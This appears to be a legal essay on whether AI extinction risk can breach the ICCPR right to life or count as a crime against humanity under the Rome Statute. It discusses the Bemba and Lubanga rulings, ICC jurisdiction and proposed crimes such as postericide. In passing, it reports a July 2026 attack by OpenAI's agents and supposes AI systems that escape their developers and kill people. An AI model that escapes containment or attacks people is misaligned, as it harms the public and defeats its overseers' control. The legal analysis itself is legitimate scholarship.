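In *Conjuring Up New Human Rights* (1984), Philip Alston warned that people were proposing new rights, including a right to tourism, so casually that human rights as a whole might lose credibility. He wanted a form of quality control, in which the UN General Assembly would commission studies and consult governments and experts before proclaiming a right. He also suggested that a new right might have to be, among other things, capable of attracting very wide international agreement and precise enough to produce identifiable obligations. Both tests would be difficult to meet for a right to be free from extinction risk, since governments disagree about the danger and nobody can say what probability would count as a violation.

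With AI, the worry is that a finding of violation would stop meaning much. If every government that tolerates advanced AI is violating the right to life, then Norway is in the same category as a state that shoots demonstrators. Governments were already uneasy about such blurring when the UN Human Rights Committee was finishing General Comment 36. According to the Committee's *Summary record of the 3538th meeting* (2018), Canada asked for a clearer line between legal obligations and best practices, although it was commenting on a paragraph about human-rights defenders.

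The United States, Australia and Japan disputed the Committee's mandate in their comments on the draft, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Resumes Discussion on Draft General Comment* (2017), and Committee members worried that more states would follow and become hostile to its work. Shany reviewed criticisms that the draft used sweeping language and mandatory wording and read too many other rights into Article 6. He replied that the right to life should not be interpreted narrowly. Interpreting Article 6 to cover AI would give these governments another grievance, over an industry that the United States does not want to constrain.

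So far, though, there is only limited evidence of such a backlash. The United States submitted its next report to the Committee in January 2021 and even answered some questions it considered out of scope, "in a spirit of cooperation". Its delegation discussed the report with the Committee in October 2023.

Sceptics of stretching human-rights treaties have a better example in Switzerland than in the United States. The Swiss parliament declared in June 2024 that the country need not do more to comply with the European Court's climate judgment. The United States became the first country to shun a UN human-rights review outright in November 2026, the Associated Press reported (ABC News, 2026). It had already missed one appointment, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026). But the Human Rights Council runs that review, and the Trump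 administration complained that the Council is biased against the United States and Israel. It did not mention expansive readings of the right to life.

Some critics think that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In March 2023 the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued that an open letter calling for a pause in AI development dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored present ones, such as worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms.

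The Committee cannot take up every issue the public worries about. The State Department complained in 2021 that it could not answer the Committee's 29 questions within the word limit, and a thirtieth about extinction would have taken space from the others. The incidents of 2026 have made this drawback smaller. A rule that developers must contain their agents would protect health records now, and it might also reduce the risk of far worse harm.

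### An old right or a new one

Jens Theilen, a legal scholar, rejects the idea that rights lose value as they multiply. In *The Inflation of Human Rights* (2021), he argues that the monetary metaphor makes a political choice look technical, because anyone who warns of inflation has already decided which rights form the valuable core. The history of domestic violence supports him. Governments long regarded it as a private matter outside human-rights law, but the Committee now asks about it routinely. Theilen's critique does not show that every extension is good, but it does mean that sceptics have to explain what is wrong with this one.

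The Committee has extended the right to life to new dangers before. Its 1984 comment on nuclear weapons, in the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comments and Recommendations*, applied that right to a technology that could kill people on an enormous scale, without proclaiming a new right. Clark (2018), in *The Committee's General Comment No. 36 on Article 6 of the Covenant*, traced how the Committee's position on these weapons grew "by accretion and cross-fertilization" from separate areas of law. Committee members described the ICCPR as a "living document" when they discussed the draft of General Comment No. 36 in 2017.

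A duty to regulate AI developers is the same kind of extension if accusers limit the claim to the right to life of people alive today. States already have to supervise dangerous private activities, so only the activity is new. Alston meant his tests for new rights, so they do not count against this version of the claim.

More ambitious versions would require new rights or duties. Many people who fear extinction worry mainly about the generations who would never be born, but the Committee regards individuals as the beneficiaries of the ICCPR. It refers to future generations when it discusses the environment, but does not give people who do not yet exist a claim of their own. A duty to reduce the risk to zero would also be new, since the Committee does not expect hospitals or drug trials to eliminate all risk.

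The proposal by Druzin and colleagues is harder to classify because it keeps the existing right but requires less evidence to trigger the duty. If that change applied to every grave but disputed danger, it would reach well beyond AI, and the dilution objection is a good reason to wait for states or courts to accept the change before relying on it. But the objection does little to justify exempting developers from the kind of supervision the Committee already expects states to exercise over bus companies.

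## Why building risky AI does not fit crimes against humanity

The objection that human-rights treaties bind only states does not apply to international criminal law, which binds individuals directly, including the people who run AI companies. But to convict a particular person, a prosecutor has to prove every element of a defined crime. The definition of crimes against humanity is a poor fit for someone who builds dangerous AI without wanting anyone to die.

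### The elements of the crime

Article 7 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (ICC) lists eleven kinds of act, including murder, extermination, enslavement and torture. A murder on its own is an ordinary domestic crime. It becomes a crime against humanity when it forms part of a widespread or systematic attack directed against civilians and the killer knows of the attack.

An attack, in this sense, is a course of conduct in which people repeatedly commit listed acts to further the policy of a state or organisation "to commit such attack". It need not involve soldiers. Under the Elements of Crimes, which member states adopted to guide the judges, the state or organisation must actively promote or encourage the attack, and judges cannot infer a policy solely from a failure to act. Officials who merely let AI companies continue their work therefore do not have such a policy.

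Article 30 adds a general requirement of "intent and knowledge". People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Few people think that AI executives want humanity to die, so the second condition matters most for AI.

Article 22 of the Rome Statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Nullum crimen sine lege*, requires judges to read the definition of a crime strictly. They may not extend it by analogy, and they must resolve any ambiguity in favor of the accused. Human-rights courts often read treaties broadly, so an argument that is plausible under the ICCPR can be hopeless under the Rome Statute.

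### Why recklessness is not enough

The main authority on Article 30 is the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia entered the Central African Republic in October 2002 to support the country's president. The prosecutor accused the militia of murder, rape and pillage, and argued that Bemba was a co-perpetrator because he had pursued a common plan knowing it would lead to crimes.

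In the ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), three judges held that Article 30 covers people who want a result and people who know that it is a "virtual certainty", meaning that it will follow unless something unexpected prevents it. Article 30 does not cover recklessness, where someone sees that a result might happen and goes ahead anyway.

The judges pointed out that the drafters wrote "will occur" rather than "may occur". A paragraph defining recklessness had also stayed in the drafts for years until a working group deleted it at the 1998 Rome conference. The judges examined the militia's behaviour on earlier campaigns but found that the evidence did not show the required state of mind. They instead sent Bemba to trial as a commander, under a provision with a lower mental element.

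An accuser can cite an earlier ruling in the case of Thomas Lubanga, another Congolese militia leader. In 2007, the judges held that Article 30 covers someone who sees a risk and accepts it. But where the risk was low, they required the accused to have clearly or expressly accepted the outcome, and an executive who spends money on preventing extinction has not done that. In 2014, the appeals judges in Lubanga's case adopted the virtual-certainty test.

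### An executive who says 10%

Suppose the head of an AI company says publicly that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and the company keeps building more capable systems.

The charge fails because building risky AI involves none of the acts listed in Article 7 of the Rome Statute. Nobody has died, so there is no murder or extermination. Article 7 also has a catch-all for "other inhumane acts", but these must intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury, and frightening the public is very unlikely to qualify.

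If the company's system later killed people, nearly all the victims would be civilians, but a prosecutor would still have to show an attack directed against them. International judges have taken this to mean that civilians must be the primary object of the attack, rather than incidental victims. A company that releases a system to sell it to people is not attacking them, even if the system ends up killing them.

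The company could perhaps count as an "organisation". In a 2010 decision on Kenya, a majority of ICC judges looked at whether a group was capable of such an attack, rather than whether it resembled a state. But this company's policy is to build AI and make money from it. Its safety work, even if inadequate, is evidence that it had no policy of killing anyone. And if there is no attack, the executive cannot have known of one.

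On the mental element, the executive certainly meant to build the system. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% thinks humanity will probably survive, and so is far from virtually certain that it won't. Under Article 30, the executive's statement is therefore evidence for the defence, even though it makes the executive look reckless. An estimate of 50% would also fall short of virtual certainty.

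An estimate that extinction was 99% likely would probably satisfy Article 30, but the prosecutor would still have to prove an attack. Tobacco executives know that cigarettes will kill many of their customers, and the ICC has never charged one with a crime against humanity. The sceptical argument therefore does not depend entirely on how likely extinction is. However, a court might be more willing to infer an attack if someone released a system that was almost sure to kill everyone, because no business purpose could explain the decision.

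### Why attempt does not help

No court would exist after extinction, so any trial would have to take place beforehand. The obvious charge would be attempt, which under Article 25 covers a person who takes a substantial step towards committing a crime that does not occur because of circumstances independent of that person's intentions.

The prosecutor would still have to prove that the executive had the state of mind that the crime itself requires. A sniper who misses is guilty of attempted murder because the sniper meant to hit. An executive who builds a system hoping it is safe, and turns out to be right, has not tried and failed to commit a crime.

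The accuser needs a charge of endangerment, which punishes people for creating a danger whether or not harm follows. The war crimes in Article 8 of the Rome Statute include something similar, a ban on medical or scientific experiments that "seriously endanger the health" of people in the power of an enemy. That provision applies only in armed conflict, so it would not cover peacetime AI development even if someone called advanced AI an experiment on humanity. It also shows that the drafters knew how to punish endangerment, and they put nothing comparable in Article 7.

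### Facts that would change the result

If the leaders of a government or an armed group used AI to design a pathogen and released it in several cities, a prosecutor could point to murders, an attack on civilians and a policy to carry it out. The attack would not have to threaten human extinction. If the police stopped the plotters just before the release, a charge of attempt could succeed, and an executive who supplied the AI system in order to help them could be guilty as an accomplice.

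Lawyers are already discussing complicity involving AI that helps armies choose targets. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) takes as its case study the Gaza conflict, in which Israel used the systems Lavender and Gospel. Some people want strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind, but Scharf and Bazzy would rather have judges adapt the existing rules on commanders and accessories. *Contemporary accomplices* (2026), an essay on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, considers whether companies that provide targeting systems could be liable under the Rome Statute.

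If a soldier commits a war crime with the help of such a system, the supplier could be complicit in that crime. *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* explains that international criminal law covers those who facilitate a crime as well as those who carry it out. The best-known precedent for suppliers is the Zyklon B case, which *Of Code and Consequence* cites as an example of individual responsibility for a company's actions. In 1946, a British military court sentenced two executives to death for supplying poison gas that they knew the SS used to kill prisoners.

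Even so, suppliers have a possible defence. The Rome Statute requires an ordinary accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a company might say its only purpose was to make a sale. This defence will not always work, because a separate provision covers helping a group that shares a criminal purpose, and under it a supplier need not aim to facilitate the crime if it knows the group intends to commit it.

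A developer whose system might escape and kill people on its own differs from these suppliers because no other person has committed a crime. An accuser could try to treat the executive as a military commander and the AI agents as subordinates, since a commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes that he should have known about. But the subordinates must have committed a crime, and AI agents cannot do so under the Rome Statute because it applies only to natural persons.

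### Whom the court could try

The same rule excludes companies. A proposal to let the ICC try them failed during the negotiations, so a prosecutor would have to charge Sam Altman or Dario Amodei rather than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Under Article 12, the ICC can normally act if the conduct occurred in a member state or if the accused is a national of one. The United States and China are not members. The UN Security Council can refer a situation to the court wherever it arises, but either country could veto a referral.

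Britain is a member of the ICC, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The ICC could therefore have jurisdiction over an American executive who directed the work from London, or over a British citizen who directed it from California. British prosecutors would come first, because under Article 17 the ICC takes over only if the states with jurisdiction are unwilling or genuinely unable to act.

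The International Criminal Court (ICC) might also have jurisdiction over work done entirely in California. In 2019, ICC judges authorised an investigation into the deportation of the Rohingya from Myanmar, even though Myanmar is not a member of the court, because the victims had fled to Bangladesh, which is a member. If an AI system built in California killed people in France, the court might similarly find that a crime had occurred partly in France. Sceptics would therefore be unwise to rely only on the fact that the United States is not a member. But jurisdiction only allows the court to hear a charge, and this charge would still lack most of the elements of a crime against humanity.

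### Law outside the Rome Statute

The accuser's best reply under present law is that the Rome Statute is not the whole of international criminal law, as stated in Articles 10 and 22. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which relied on customary law, accepted a lower mental element than the Statute requires. In a 2003 judgment that the Bemba judges cited, it described a killing as intentional if the killer engages in life-endangering behaviour and "makes peace" with the likelihood of death. The tribunal also held that crimes against humanity do not require a policy.

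This weakens any sceptical argument that relies on Bemba alone, because the exclusion of recklessness may be specific to the Rome Statute. But the Yugoslav tribunal still required an attack directed against a civilian population, and its murder cases concerned people who had died. Customary international law would lower two of the barriers to convicting the executive and leave the others in place.

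### Proposals for new crimes

In 2017 the philosopher Catriona McKinnon proposed a crime of "postericide", which would punish intentional or reckless conduct capable of causing the near extinction of humanity. It would not require an attack or any deaths. If it were law, the executive's 10% estimate would help the prosecution. But recklessness usually means taking an unreasonable risk, so the executive could still argue that the risk was justified because less careful rivals would otherwise build the same system.

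The proposed crime of omnicide is narrower, since it would cover only the intentional destruction of humanity. Its proponents consider it distinct from both genocide and crimes against humanity, and they worry that new technologies could enable many states and private groups to cause extinction on their own. An executive who hoped to avoid extinction would not be guilty of omnicide, unlike a cult that set out to end humanity.

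The proposal to make ecocide an international crime has made more diplomatic progress. In 2021 a panel of lawyers defined ecocide as unlawful or wanton acts committed with knowledge that they are substantially likely to cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed adding it to the Rome Statute in 2024. The definition covers recklessness, but it might not apply to an AI system that killed people without severely damaging the environment. An act is also wanton only if it disregards damage that would be clearly excessive in relation to the expected benefits, which AI executives expect to be enormous.

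People who propose a new crime do not always concede that the conduct is lawful now. When Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1944, the killings he described were already murder. He proposed the new crime to identify a further wrong, the attempt to destroy a people. Advocates of making omnicide a crime can argue something similar, because anyone who deliberately tried to kill everyone would already be attempting murder.

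The main innovation of the proposed crime of postericide is to punish reckless people who have not attacked anyone, whom the law on crimes against humanity does not cover. Even if the present law is unclear, Article 22 of the Rome Statute resolves ambiguity in favour of the accused. Anyone who proposes the new crime therefore largely accepts the sceptics' point about the Statute, but concedes nothing about a state's duty to protect life. The crime would also apply only to conduct after it came into force.

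Negotiations on a separate treaty on crimes against humanity are unlikely to change this. States plan to hold the main conference in 2028 and 2029. Their starting draft, by the UN's International Law Commission, copies the definition in Article 7 almost word for word. Some states and campaigners want to add acts such as gender apartheid, but these would still have to form part of an attack on civilians. The draft would also require states, where appropriate and subject to their own law, to make companies liable, which might matter to a supplier of targeting systems.

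In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, an article on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, Pearce uses the ICC as a model for enforcing a future AI treaty, which might cap the computing power that developers use. He would borrow the ICC's rules on cooperation between states and its practice of leaving cases to national courts where possible, so that a company that breaks the rules in one country cannot profit in another. Pearce takes extinction seriously, but he discusses penalties that states would have to create, and he thinks states are unlikely to put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court.

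### Calls for prosecution in September 2026

Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, seems to disagree that new law is needed. In a note promoting her article in The Atlantic, Kayyem (2026) wrote that "we also have the tools now to criminally punish" people who threaten our right to stay alive. Her note does not identify those tools or make clear whether they belong to domestic or international law. A sceptic about international law can agree with her if she means domestic law, but if she means crimes against humanity, she needs to explain how building risky AI meets the requirement of an attack on a civilian population.

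In *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) argues that AI companies are failing to control a product they know is dangerous, and that existing laws can deal with the damage. He clearly means domestic law, though he does not expect the current US Justice Department to use it. By contrast, Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* describes conduct like the July attack by OpenAI's agents as "a crime in substance but not in law" and proposes a new corporate offence that builds on American and British models.

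Drunk driving is a good comparison, because it is an offence even when the driver hits no one. Many American states also have a general offence of recklessly endangering other people, which doesn't require an attack on civilians or virtual certainty of death. That offence would fit the executive in the example much better than anything in the Rome Statute. But the prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the danger was real, and experts still disagree about that.
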